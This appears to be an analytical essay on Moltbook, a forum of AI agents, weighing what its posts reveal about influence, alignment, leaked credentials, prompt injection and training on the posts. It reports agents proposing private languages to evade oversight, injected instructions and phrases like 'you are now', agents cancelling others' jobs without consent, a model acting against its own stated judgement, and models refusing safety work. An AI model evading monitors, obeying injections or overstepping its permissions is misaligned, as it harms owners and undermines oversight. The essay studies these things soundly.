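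Copies of one model may agree because they all prefer the same letter, as they did in one version of the game. When the list was the full alphabet, groups always settled on A, which the agents preferred before they had met anyone. With the ten-letter list, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preference at the start, and the winning letter varied from run to run, which only the agents' encounters can explain. In a two-letter version, agents almost always kept their letter if they had matched in their first round and switched if they had not.

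Ashery and colleagues also intervened in the groups. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers added agents that always used a rival name, whatever the others did. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched to the rival name. Because the researchers introduced the cause, neither homophily nor a shared model can explain the switch.

Moltbook lacks much of what led agents to agree in the game. There, agents were rewarded for agreeing and learned at once whether they had agreed. On the forum, agents gain or lose little by using the same word as everyone else, and 97.3% of the comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected received no upvotes.

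Memory is harder to compare. The game showed each agent its last five rounds before every choice, while a Moltbook agent sees whatever the feed offers and any notes it has kept. In the set-up described in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, OpenClaw kept one continuous session for each agent and summarised the older text when the context window filled up, so a post read days earlier could survive in some form. Erasing the memory of two agents in the same experiment produced no consistent result. A cautious agent without memory wrote in 11 submolts, compared with four for its counterpart with memory, but a freer agent without memory wrote in five, compared with eight.

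Repeated partners matter less than one might expect. Partners in the game were random and anonymous, and in groups of 200 the same two agents would seldom have met again, yet these groups reached agreement about as fast as smaller ones. The agents did, however, choose from the same short list in every round, whereas a forum agent rarely faces the same small choice twice. OpenAI's test agents on the public wikis did face recurring choices, such as how to label a test round, and they followed the labels on the page even though they remembered nothing from earlier runs.

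### An experiment that would settle the question

Randomly choosing which agents see a post would remove most of the ambiguity. The agents that see it and those that don't would then have, on average, the same mix of models, personas, owners and instructions. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance would have to come from the post.

Researchers have run such experiments on people. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite one from 2013, by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor, in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), accounts that appeared to be humans or bots gave awards to Reddit users and either praised them or told them they had won a lottery. The awards did not make users more active, and lottery awards from bots could make them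 less active, but awards did encourage users to communicate directly.

In the simplest version for Moltbook, researchers would upvote a random half of new posts. They could then see whether the vote attracts more votes and comments, and whether the author goes on to write more posts, or more posts like that one. But the feed can rank posts by score, so an upvote also makes a post more visible, and only the forum's operator could change the displayed score without moving the post. A vote also can't affect an agent that never checks its posts, so the researchers would need logs of what each agent had fetched.

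Random feeds would test influence more directly. The operator could invent two equally good names for a common problem, such as a heartbeat that fails halfway through, and show posts with one name to a random half of the agents and posts with the other name to the rest. Researchers would then check which name the agents use days later in their own threads. An agent that repeats the name in a direct reply has only continued the text in front of it, as the autocomplete reading predicts. If agents still use the name a week later and it then spreads to agents that never saw the original posts, that would be substantial evidence for the society reading. To test whether agents kept using the name because of their private notes, researchers could erase the notes of a random subset of agents that they run themselves.

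The two groups would have to stay apart, because an agent in one group could pick up a name from an agent in the other. The operator could keep their feeds separate throughout the experiment. Accounts with the same owner should go into the same group.

A random split would also improve on the evidence from the six instruction changes. If the operator sent a new checklist to a random half of the agents and the old one to the rest, token floods and launch-week crowds would affect both halves, so the difference between the halves would show the checklist's effect.

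Smaller effects take more agents to detect. Suppose 10% of agents would use a given name anyway. Researchers would need about 200 independent agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. Outside researchers could run that many agents themselves and filter the feed before each agent reads it. Detecting a rise to 12% would take about 3,800 agents in each group, which probably only the forum's operator could arrange.

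## What posts can show about the aims of AI models

Some of Moltbook's most famous posts call for the end of humanity. Even if nobody can tell whether these posts influenced other agents, they raise the question of whether the models that wrote them have aims their developers never intended. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes alignment in terms of conduct, as "whether an AI model reliably acts as intended". This includes acting within the limits people have set. Moltbook's public record, however, is almost entirely text.

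### A ladder of claims

People who cite the forum as evidence about alignment make claims of very different strengths. The table lists six, from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs beyond the claims above it |
|---|---|
| Such text exists on the forum | A post in the record, since some famous screenshots were forgeries |
| It makes up a given share of posts | A defined set of posts and a classifier with known error rates |
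| Agents produce it unprompted | The owner's messages, the persona file and whatever else the agent had in view |
| A given model is disposed to produce it | Many runs of a known model under varied personas and instructions |
| The model would act on it | Records of what the model did when it had the means and the opportunity |
| The model has a hidden aim | Actions that serve the same aim in different situations, and signs of concealment |

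If an account posts that humans are a failure, its owner may have asked for a villain, in which case the post shows only that the agent went along with the request. Even without any request from the owner, the agent may have picked up the idea from the feed. Fortune pointed out that once one bot posts about robot consciousness, the post enters the context window of every bot that reads it and leads to more posts like it. One prompted post can therefore lead to many that no owner requested.

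If a model wrote such posts under many different personas and with nothing similar in its feed, that would be good evidence that it is disposed to write them. It still wouldn't show that the model would harm anyone, because a model can often write about a science-fiction theme without behaving like the characters in it.

The ladder describes how far a text can support a conclusion, not the stages by which a model becomes dangerous. A model could have a hidden aim and never post about it, so a lack of evidence for the weaker claims doesn't refute the stronger ones.

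Published claims often go further than the posts they are based on. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68* is headlined "Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior", but its opening refers to "troubling patterns in what's being posted". Those patterns show that the text exists, but calling them risky behaviour also suggests something about what the agents do.

*About half of Moltbook posts show desire for self-improvement* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to check 1,000 Moltbook posts from January 31 for 48 traits related to safety. The model labeled 52.5% of them as showing a desire for self-improvement. The author called the agents' "fixation" on the subject concerning and wrote of a drive to self-improve, which is a claim about the agents' dispositions.

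The author withdrew the results on February 11, after other language models answered the same questions very differently and the estimates for several traits changed by roughly 20–30%. Random sampling error in 1,000 posts is about three percentage points either way, so the choice of classifier mattered far more than the sample size. The author concluded that spending a day building a test set would have caught the problem.

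PauseAI's *Is the birth of Moltbook a seminal moment* makes the strongest claim, warning of an AI that acts without anyone's knowledge, driven towards "some arbitrary goal". PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Its warning about what future systems might do could be right, but supporting it requires evidence other than forum posts.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence, about conduct, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether four known models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, though two Claude models frequently refused to take part in safety-related work. The test was narrow, covering four models in one kind of job, but the researchers knew which models they had, what the task was and what each model did.

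### Hostility to humans

Using a keyword search, Zhang and colleagues classified 646 of 137,485 posts (0.47%) as anti-human and 13,644 (9.92%) as pro-human, a ratio of 1 to 21. They describe the hostile content as "marginal and often satirical". Li's separate keyword search gave a similar share, 0.43%, for the days before the February outage.

The ratio is reassuring about the forum's tone but is weak evidence about the models' aims. Developers train models to be friendly, so we would expect friendly posts from nearly any model, whatever else it might do.

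Riegler and Gautam (2026), of the Norwegian research institute Simula, took a much graver view in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*. They analysed 19,802 posts from the first three days and rated the overall risk "critical". They wrote that the normalisation of anti-human rhetoric among agents raised serious alignment and safety concerns.

Riegler and Gautam's own counts show little hostility. Their category for harmful content, which covers both offensive usernames and anti-human manifestos, has "7+" items, or about one for every 2,800 posts. They classified two-thirds of all posts as positive. They also report that average sentiment fell by 43% in 72 hours, but it was still mildly positive at the end. The fall was measured from launch day, when very few agents were posting.

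The critical rating may still be fair as a judgement about security, since it also covers prompt injection and financial scams, and a rare attack can do serious damage. A concern about alignment based on a few manifestos is much harder to defend.

Riegler and Gautam put weight on the manifestos' huge scores, while accepting that someone may have manipulated the votes. They list four posts:

| Account | Post | Score on January 31 |
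|---|---|---|
| Shellraiser | A Message from Shellraiser | 315,446 |
| evil | THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE | 65,306 |
| Shipyard | We Did Not Come Here to Obey | 64,043 |
| evil | The Silicon Zoo: Breaking The Glass | 30,282 |

Two of the four came from one account. The other two came from accounts with the same names as two cryptocurrency tokens, SHELLRAISER and SHIPYARD, which the same report lists among the forum's token launches. Whoever ran those accounts probably had something to sell, and posts from a rebellious machine would help publicize it.

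The scores look unreliable. Zhang and colleagues, whose data run to February 5, give "TOTAL PURGE" a score of 190. Unless the account posted it twice, more than 99% of its votes disappeared within days, which suggests that most were fake. The top post in their data had 730,718 upvotes, nearly four times the number of agents that had written anything by October, according to De Marzo and colleagues. Votes from accounts that never write may explain some of the gap, but another agent had already publicised a flaw in the voting system.

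Three of the four highest-scoring posts urged agents towards "autonomy" or "breaking free". They came from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, three of the four accounts that Li linked to a scripted flood of comments, so the posts' scores are poor evidence that thousands of agents wanted to break free. Riegler later put more emphasis on people, describing humans manipulating the bots as well as bots manipulating each other in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*.

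### How classifiers miscount rare posts

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 0.4% of posts are truly hostile. A classifier catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (its false-positive rate). Out of 100,000 posts:

- 400 are hostile, and the classifier flags 360 of them.
- 99,600 are not hostile, and the classifier flags 996 of them.

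The classifier flags 1,356 posts, but only 360 of them, about 27%, are hostile. A researcher who counted every flagged post as hostile would report a rate of 1.36%, more than three times the true figure.

The error can be corrected if both rates are known. With sensitivity s and false-positive rate f,

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (1.356% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.4%, which is the true rate. But the answer depends heavily on f when the content is rare. The next table applies the formula to Zhang and colleagues' 0.47%, using invented error rates because they don't report any.

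| Share of hostile posts caught | Share of other posts wrongly flagged | True hostile share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.41% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 0.19% |
| 90% | 0.47% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 1.24% |

A keyword search could flag a post that quotes a manifesto to condemn it, and could miss a threat in unusual words. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may over- or under-count. Their broader list of safety keywords marked 74% of the content in m/sport as safety discussion, which suggests that some of their lists match a lot of ordinary text. The similar figure from Li's search doesn't rule out such errors, because two keyword searches can make the same mistakes.

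Reading the posts would help more than running another classifier. Two people could read all 646 flagged posts in a few days and separate threats from jokes, quotations and fiction. Finding hostile posts that the search missed would take more work. If they read 1,000 random unflagged posts and found no hostile ones, hostile posts could still make up as much as 0.3% of all unflagged posts (at 95% confidence). That would be about 410 missed posts, nearly two-thirds as many as the search flagged.

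Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how many transcripts it can take to find a few rare events. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed. Anthropic already knew about all four, and the search found no others as severe.

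The first scan had a low hit rate because it was deliberately broad. Anthropic could check each candidate against a transcript of what the model had done, whereas a researcher who flags a hostile post on Moltbook usually has only the post and its replies.

Once researchers had a reliable count, they would next need to find out which models write such posts unprompted. That would mean running their own agents, as the Columbia team did with 13 agents and about 400 sessions each. If every session produced one post and 0.4% of posts were hostile, the experiment would yield about 21 hostile posts, or fewer than two per agent. Comparing models would therefore take a much larger experiment, or one that focused on situations where hostile posts are more common.

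### Proposals for private languages

Proposals for agents-only languages also worried people, because a private language could help agents avoid human supervision. *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Beltoft, Brach and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, analysed more than 500 Moltbook posts that proposed new languages. The proposals' stated purposes ranged from token efficiency (saying the same thing in less text, and so at lower cost) to evading oversight.

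The count shows that the idea came up repeatedly and wasn't limited to one agent's joke or a single viral screenshot, although one owner can run many accounts and agents can repeat what they read. The study also shows that evasion was an openly stated purpose in some posts, which matters to anyone who monitors agents by reading their messages.

The proposals were probably a small share of what agents wrote. If they all came from a collection the size of the Moltbook Files, which some of the same researchers compiled, 500 proposals would be about one post in 460. The share would be smaller in the larger corpora.

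A count of proposals for a language also covers only the first step toward using one to evade oversight. Another agent would then have to learn the language, and the two would have to exchange messages in it that both understood. Finally, they would have to use it for something their owners would have stopped.

Researchers could look for the later stages in the same records by searching for posts in a proposed language from agents whose owners were not the proposer's. A reply that used information found only in the coded message would be much better evidence of understanding than one that merely looked similar, since models are good at imitating a style.

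Agents may be able to do this, since the groups in Ashery and colleagues' naming game readily agreed on shared names when they had a reason to.

Intent is harder to establish than use. An agent that proposes a shorter notation may only be trying to save its owner money, even if people find the result unreadable. An agent that says it wants to escape human notice may be following a persona or continuing a familiar story. Announcing the plan on a public website undermines its secrecy, which makes it more likely that the agent is playing a role, though a model could have a real aim and pursue it clumsily.

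### The gap between words and conduct

Hostile words may be some evidence of a hostile aim, but how much depends on how often models with and without that aim would write them.

Suppose that 1% of models have a hidden aim hostile to people, and that 0.5% of their posts are hostile. Suppose also that 0.4% of other models' posts are hostile, because those models draw on the same science-fiction themes. If we pick a model at random and its next post is hostile, the probability that it has the hidden aim rises from 1% to only about 1.25%.

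A model that was good at hiding its aim would avoid such posts. If models with the hidden aim wrote them only 0.1% of the time, the same post would lower the probability of a hidden aim to about 0.25%. All of these rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Without them, we can't tell whether a hostile post makes a hidden aim more or less likely, or by how much.

Reassuring statements have the same weakness as evidence. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 often called an action harmful when researchers asked about it, yet took that action during testing. Thousands of pro-human posts therefore can't show that the models that wrote them would treat people well.

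Posts are much better evidence when writing them is part of the conduct in question. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts by the OpenAI agents that had shared answers on public wikis. The researchers could work out the agents' task, so the posts were evidence of what the agents were doing. On Moltbook, spam and posts written to manipulate other agents are also evidence of this kind. A manifesto rarely is, because it describes what its author supposedly wants to do somewhere else.

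### Two experiments on group risk

Concern about hostile posts may also overlook dangerous groups of agents that don't sound dangerous. In two experiments from autumn 2026, groups of agents produced worse results than a single agent, for reasons unrelated to hostility to humans.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave each job to both a single agent and a team of one project manager and eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

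No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

Teams of agents built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points), while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore couldn't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from the same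 team's results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it endangered patients and to try to fix it. Across all five models, controlling for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage over the team from 24 points to 4.

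That analysis suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't assign the three behaviours at random. They also used a language model to label the behaviours, and it could see how each run had turned out. The model had to quote evidence for every label, but seeing the result could still have affected what it looked for. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less well.

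The researchers controlled the changes to the teams, so those changes provide firmer evidence. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification, which brought most teams close to the single agent's level.

In that experiment, all the agents in a team worked towards the same goals. Moltbook's agents have different owners, so *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is a closer comparison. It covers 77 scenarios in which several people's agents shared something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. It compares teams in which each person had their own agent with a single coordinator that served everyone.

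In the budget scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers together needed more computing than was available. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message one another and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams also had a greater share of idle members. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

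The models also differed in how they treated other agents. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Researchers couldn't detect this difference in a forum corpus that rarely records which model each agent uses, even if the agents posted about every job.

Forum records also don't show what was in an agent's context window when it acted. In the group-order scenarios, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and someone's agent later placed the order. The request had been sent to that agent in 94–99% of completed team orders, but it was in the agent's context window when the agent placed the order in only 47–67%. A researcher with only the messages would have thought that nearly every ordering agent knew about the request. When the researchers reran failed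 orders and made agents read their messages before checking out, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.

Neither experiment estimates how often groups fail in everyday use, because the researchers designed the tasks to create conflicts. The coordinator in *Worse Together* also had the advantage of receiving everyone's requests directly. Separate agents don't always do worse than a coordinator. With better instructions, Opus 5 teams in the clinic scenarios succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for a coordinator without those instructions.

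Even so, researchers can learn things from the experiments that they can't learn from Moltbook's statistics. The experiments include a comparison with a single agent on the same model, a measure of whether the job went well, and changes that the researchers made themselves. A count of hostile posts would miss nearly all of the failures.

### Why steered posts and low rates are not reassuring

Moltbook posts can be harmful even if they don't reveal hidden aims. *When Agents Talk* argues that harmful activity there needn't reflect an agent's own intent, because a person can configure an agent to spread spam or manipulate others. That is a reason to look for the person responsible, but the activity is just as dangerous for the agents that read it and for their owners, who may lose passwords or money.

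A post whose talk of liberation comes from old novels could still do harm by persuading an agent to ignore its instructions. Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9% of replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, while 17.0% treated the attack as a philosophical question. These replies don't show whether the agents acted on the attacks, but an attacker who reaches thousands of agents needs only a few of them to act.

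A steered post can also show what people can get a model to do. If an owner asked for a call to exterminate humanity and the model wrote one, its safeguards allowed that request. This matters for misuse even if the model has no hostile aim. To establish it, researchers would need to know which model wrote the post and that a person hadn't typed it.

A low rate of hostile posts also doesn't show that the models are safe. The rate averages over many models and owners, so one badly behaved model with few users would hardly affect it. Most agents on a forum also only read and write, while an agent that controls a company's servers has incentives and opportunities to misbehave that a forum doesn't offer.

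Rare failures also add up. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks. It would have a 99% chance of completing a test of 1,000 tasks without an incident. If people gave it ten million tasks a day, it would do something seriously harmful about 100 times a day.

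## Harms recorded in posts and effects on later training

Some harms on Moltbook don't depend on who wrote a post or why. If a post contains a working password, any reader can use it, whether an agent leaked it by mistake or a person pasted it in. Authorship also matters less when researchers use the posts in an experiment, for example by training a model on them and measuring how it changes.

A working password in a post puts someone's account at risk no matter who wrote it, but the stronger claim that agents leak their owners' secrets needs evidence that an agent wrote the post.

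### Passwords and access keys

When Brach and colleagues masked personal information in the Moltbook Files, their software flagged 140 apparent passwords, 48 apparent API keys and 7 apparent seed phrases. A seed phrase is a list of words that restores a cryptocurrency wallet and gives full control of the money in it.

These counts come from pattern matching alone. Anything that began with "sk-" and continued for another 20 to 100 characters counted as an API key. Whatever followed the word "password" and a separator counted as a password, so "password: required" might count. A seed phrase was any run of 12 or more consecutive words from a standard list of 2,048 English words. Genuine 12-word phrases have a built-in check that only about one random phrase in 16 would pass, so researchers could easily rule out most accidental matches.

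Counts of API keys vary enormously between studies.

| Study | Posts and comments | API-key matches | Did the keys work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.48 million | 572 | No check reported |
| Brach and colleagues | 2.4 million | 48 | No check reported |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 8.0 million | 26 | None confirmed |

The smallest collection has the most matches, so the search patterns must differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues report at least one string in the format of a real Anthropic key, but their pattern probably also caught text that wasn't a key. Some Moltbook posts contain sample commands with the placeholder YOUR_API_KEY. Zhang and colleagues also searched for seven other kinds of sensitive text. One agent, EmpusaAI, accounted for 8,118 of their 25,376 matches.

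Zerhoudi and colleagues tried keys on the services they seemed to belong to. None worked, but the researchers could match only 12 distinct keys to a service (Amazon's cloud, GitHub, Google Cloud or Stripe). Some keys were already several days old, so their owners may have cancelled them. Most of the other strings, including 55 distinct passwords, had too little context to test.

Results from GitHub, where programmers share code, suggest that finding no working keys among 12 is weak evidence that there were none. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for connecting AI models to outside tools, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. If Moltbook's keys were valid at the same rate, a test of 12 would find no working key about a third of the time (0.912¹² ≈ 0.33), and the 48 matches in the Moltbook Files would include about four that worked.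 *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that detecting a credential doesn't establish that anyone exploited it, which is true even of a working key.

A posted key can also be bait, and counting it as a leak would misclassify an attacker as a victim. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes a post in which an agent claimed to be sharing its abusive owner's Ethereum key in revenge. Other posts from the same account told agents to build a tool that would transfer cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. *When Agents Talk* quotes another post that offered free access to Claude Opus 4.5 with the key "sk-free". An agent that accepted would send its prompts through a stranger's server, and the stranger could read them and alter the replies.

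### Wallet addresses

Anyone can send money to a cryptocurrency address, but only someone with the matching private key can spend from it. Posting an address therefore doesn't expose the money to theft, though it can link an agent's owner to a permanent public record of payments.

That public record also makes addresses much easier to check than passwords. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for transactions at each distinct address they found.

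| Currency | Distinct addresses | With at least one transaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 12,470 | 3,529 | 28% |
| Solana | 19,664 | 1,169 | 6% |
| Bitcoin | 230 | 34 | 15% |

An Ethereum address contains 40 hexadecimal digits, so a made-up one would almost never match an address in use. The 3,529 with transactions are almost certainly real, and others may be too, since a new wallet has no transactions yet. Solana addresses are strings of letters and digits with no distinctive prefix, so the search may have also caught other codes, which could explain the low share.

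Anyone can post the address of a popular token or an exchange, so a transaction at a posted address doesn't show that the agent or its owner controlled it. It also doesn't show that Moltbook led to a payment. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined a random sample and found that several of the transactions had happened long before the posts. Researchers could test for a connection by comparing payments before and after an address first appeared on the forum. If a scammer's address was empty until then and received money from many wallets within hours, that would be good evidence of harm.

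### Injected instructions

A post containing instructions planted for other agents shows that agents reading the forum may be exposed to them, but not that any agent obeyed. *When Agents Talk* states that it didn't measure whether the attacks worked.

Even estimates of exposure to prompt injection differ widely. Gautam and colleagues flagged 0.35% of posts in their archive as injections. Riegler and Gautam flagged 2.6% (506 posts) in the first three days, including 59 duplicates from one account. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) flagged 10.07% of 137,014 posts and comments, but its categories included embedded marketing and phrases such as "you are now". Keane reports a rate of 18.85% for an earlier, smaller sample and attributes the difference to one prolific account. However, the paper's counts for that sample (4,209 of 47,735) give 8.8%, so the rate rose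 slightly as the sample grew.

Some injections would leave traces if they worked. *When Agents Talk* found 1,884 posts from two accounts that imitated system messages and asked agents for upvotes and follows. Researchers could check whether these posts got more upvotes than similar spam that didn't ask for any. But one person probably ran both accounts and could have added upvotes from other accounts.

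### Training a model on Moltbook posts

Brach and colleagues also tested how training on Moltbook posts affects a model. They further trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the titles and text of about 232,000 posts. As a control, they trained the same model in the same way on an equal number of Reddit samples.

The training used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The trained model uses W + sBA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are narrow matrices that the training adjusts and s is a fixed scale. The rank, which is the number of columns in B, limits how complex the correction can be. The scales in the table follow from the other settings in the paper.

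| Strength | Rank | Passes through the data | Peak learning rate | Scale s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64 | 1 | 0.0001 | 8.0 |
| Medium | 128 | 2 | 0.0001 | 11.3 |
| High | 256 | 3 | 0.00005 | 8.0 |

They measured truthfulness with *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark designed around common misconceptions. It has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, and a model can learn the same false answers by imitating human text. In the multiple-choice version, MC1, each question has one correct answer and usually four or five wrong ones. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that the original method calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer and takes the most probable as its choice.

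Brach and colleagues also looked for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They asked each model a standard set of questions ten times, and another model, DeepSeek-3.2, scored the answers from 1 to 100 for alignment and coherence.

| Model | TruthfulQA (MC1) | Alignment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 36.6% | 93.1 ± 3.7 | 99.4 ± 1.2 |
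| Moltbook, low | 23.1% | 90.6 ± 3.9 | 96.9 ± 2.6 |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2% | 80.0 ± 15.3 | 88.8 ± 11.4 |
| Moltbook, high | 18.7% | 92.5 ± 6.6 | 94.4 ± 4.3 |
| Reddit, low | 20.9% | 92.5 ± 4.1 | 98.8 ± 1.6 |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3% | 75.0 ± 16.8 | 89.4 ± 21.5 |
| Reddit, high | 21.4% | 86.9 ± 2.6 | 90.0 ± 11.4 |

### What the Reddit control changes

At the highest strength, correct answers on TruthfulQA fell from 299 to 153 after training on Moltbook and to 175 after training on Reddit. The drop with Reddit was therefore 85% as large as the drop with Moltbook. The 22-question gap could easily be chance, and at the lowest strength the Moltbook model answered more questions correctly than the Reddit model, 189 to 171.

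The model's truthfulness halved after training on text from AI agents, but the Reddit control suggests that the cause is something the two kinds of training share. Brach and colleagues conclude that the drop is a general effect of training on social media, and that Moltbook is probably "more of a harmless slopocalypse" than a special danger.

Blaming social media in general would require another control, because a chat model trained only on raw posts may lose some of its earlier training as an assistant, whatever the posts contain. Brach and colleagues could test this by training the same model on encyclopedia articles, for example.

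The truthfulness test may also miss a real difference between Moltbook and Reddit, because all six trained models scored close to random guessing. Their scores ranged from 18.7% to 23.1%, and guessing would get roughly 20% of the questions right.

The two training sets had the same number of samples but may not have had the same amount of text. Moltbook posts averaged 3,383 characters. The models trained on Reddit lost about as much truthfulness as those trained on Moltbook, so if the Reddit samples were much shorter, Reddit text would have reduced truthfulness more per word.

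The alignment results are much weaker evidence. Brach and colleagues describe a consistent decline to 70–80% on Moltbook text, but only the model trained at medium strength fell that far. The other two Moltbook models scored 90.6 and 92.5, close to the original model's 93.1. At medium strength, the intervals for both Moltbook and Reddit are wide and overlap with the original model's. The six-point drop after the strongest training on Reddit is the hardest decline to attribute to chance.

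The intervals are probably wide because few scores went into each average. Allowing for rounding, all 14 published averages for alignment and coherence are multiples of 0.625, as they would be if each came from eight scores in steps of five. Ten answers to each question should have produced many more scores, and their averages would rarely all be multiples of 0.625. With only eight scores, one low score could explain most of the medium-strength result. For example, seven scores averaging 87 and one of 30 would give an average of 80, with an interval of about ±14.

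Alignment fell most at medium strength. The "high" setting had half the learning rate and a smaller scale, so the medium setting may have changed the model more abruptly. Coherence was also lowest at medium strength, and the judge may have marked some confused answers as misaligned.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may be misaligned in entirely different ways. It tested eight open-weight models on thirteen training datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, with harmless datasets as controls. Models trained on Moltbook and on Reddit could therefore have similar average scores but behave badly in different ways.

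Brach and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one base model, one judge and one truthfulness benchmark. A larger model, or one from another developer, might be more or less affected. Another judge might score the same answers differently, as happened when the LessWrong author re-checked posts for signs of a desire for self-improvement. TruthfulQA mainly tests whether a model repeats misconceptions, so a low score doesn't show that the model would lie about its own actions. Nobody appears to have published a replication. A good one would match the two sources by number of words, train several base models, repeat each run and collect many more scores.

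### Forum text in future training data

Moltbook would make up a tiny part of any future model's training data. The posts in the Moltbook Files contain 23.2 million words, or about two in every million words of a ten-trillion-word training set. Developers would normally train the model to act as an assistant afterwards, whereas Brach and colleagues trained a finished assistant on forum posts alone. Their experiment therefore probably overstates the average effect on future models. It is less informative about rare effects, such as a model memorising a password and repeating it to a user.

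Brach and colleagues also worry that Moltbook's links to itself could increase its share of future training data. Programs that collect training data often find web pages by following links, so these links could lead them to copy more of the forum. Posts in their collection linked to moltbook.com 13,352 times, compared with 4,674 times for GitHub, the next most common domain. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that more than 80% of shared links led to the platform's own infrastructure.

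This is plausible, but Brach and colleagues didn't measure how much of Moltbook any such program had collected. Internal links would add little if the program could already find the posts through the forum's listings. Developers can also limit how many pages they take from one site and remove duplicates before training.

Brach and colleagues recommend that developers treat text from agent forums much like other unfiltered social media, but also screen it for leaked credentials and heavy self-linking. They note that Moltbook-Crawl and the Observatory Archive publish posts as captured. A key masked in the Moltbook Files may therefore still be readable in another public copy, and it remains usable until its owner cancels it.
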